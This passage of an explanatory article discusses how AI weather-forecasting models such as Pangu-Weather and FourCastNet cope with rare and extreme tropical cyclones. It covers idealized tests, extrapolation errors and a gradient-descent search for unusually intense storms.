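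The test with motionless air is especially informative because low pressure of this kind almost never occurs without wind outside the tropics. The predicted wind took several hours to build up and turn, whereas a model that looked up the most similar past weather would probably have filled in the usual wind immediately. But Hakim and Masanam compared the results with theory and earlier studies, not with a physics-based model running the same tests. They describe the agreement as "qualitative, if not quantitative".

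### How a model can pass one test and fail the other

These disturbances put ordinary values into an unusual arrangement. The heating was slight, the low-pressure areas began weak, and Pangu-Weather had trained on records that included strong hurricanes. By contrast, Sun and colleagues' networks had to predict pressures and winds more extreme than those of any tropical storm in their training data. A network that has learned how neighbouring values affect each other within a familiar range can respond well to a new arrangement, but it hasn't necessarily learned how those effects change outside that range.

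The equation for cyclone winds shows how such an error could arise. At 100 km from the centre and a latitude of 20°, the height $Z$ must rise by 0.5 metres per kilometre for a wind of 20 metres per second, and by 1.1 metres per kilometre for a wind of 30 metres per second. Suppose a network fits this part of the curve well and continues it as a straight line. At 60 metres per second, it would predict a rise of 2.8 metres per kilometre. The correct value is 4.0, because the first term grows with the square of the wind speed. Tests with winds between 20 and 30 metres per second wouldn't reveal the error. This is only an illustration, since FourCastNet didn't reproduce the relation accurately even for familiar storms.

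Sun and colleagues' networks, which were trained without strong cyclones, fit this explanation because they still forecast weak cyclones well. Running Hakim and Masanam's hurricane test on them would also be useful. Even in a network that can't produce a Category 5 storm, a weak disturbance might well start to grow, but die out if the air is dry.

Rare events can be hard to predict even when they are not unusually strong. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicts tropical cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall, but not the rare sudden turns of storms such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

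Newer models have improved. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three of them on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational models had a larger advantage over a leading physics-based system near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. Their developers had trained them on ERA5 and then fine-tuned them on more recent data from weather forecasting. After fine-tuning, the relation between wind and pressure in their cyclones matched the newer data, but the range of intensities was still close to that of ERA5. A model can therefore learn a new physical relation without much change in the intensity of its storms. Nobody had withheld strong cyclones from these models' training data, so their good results don't contradict Sun and colleagues.

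A weather model can also produce storms unlike any on record if someone searches for them. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and used gradient descent to find small changes to the initial weather that would send it towards the US East Coast. The resulting storm followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. However, the real atmosphere might not have responded to those changes in the same way. One way to check would be to run a physics-based model from the altered starting conditions.
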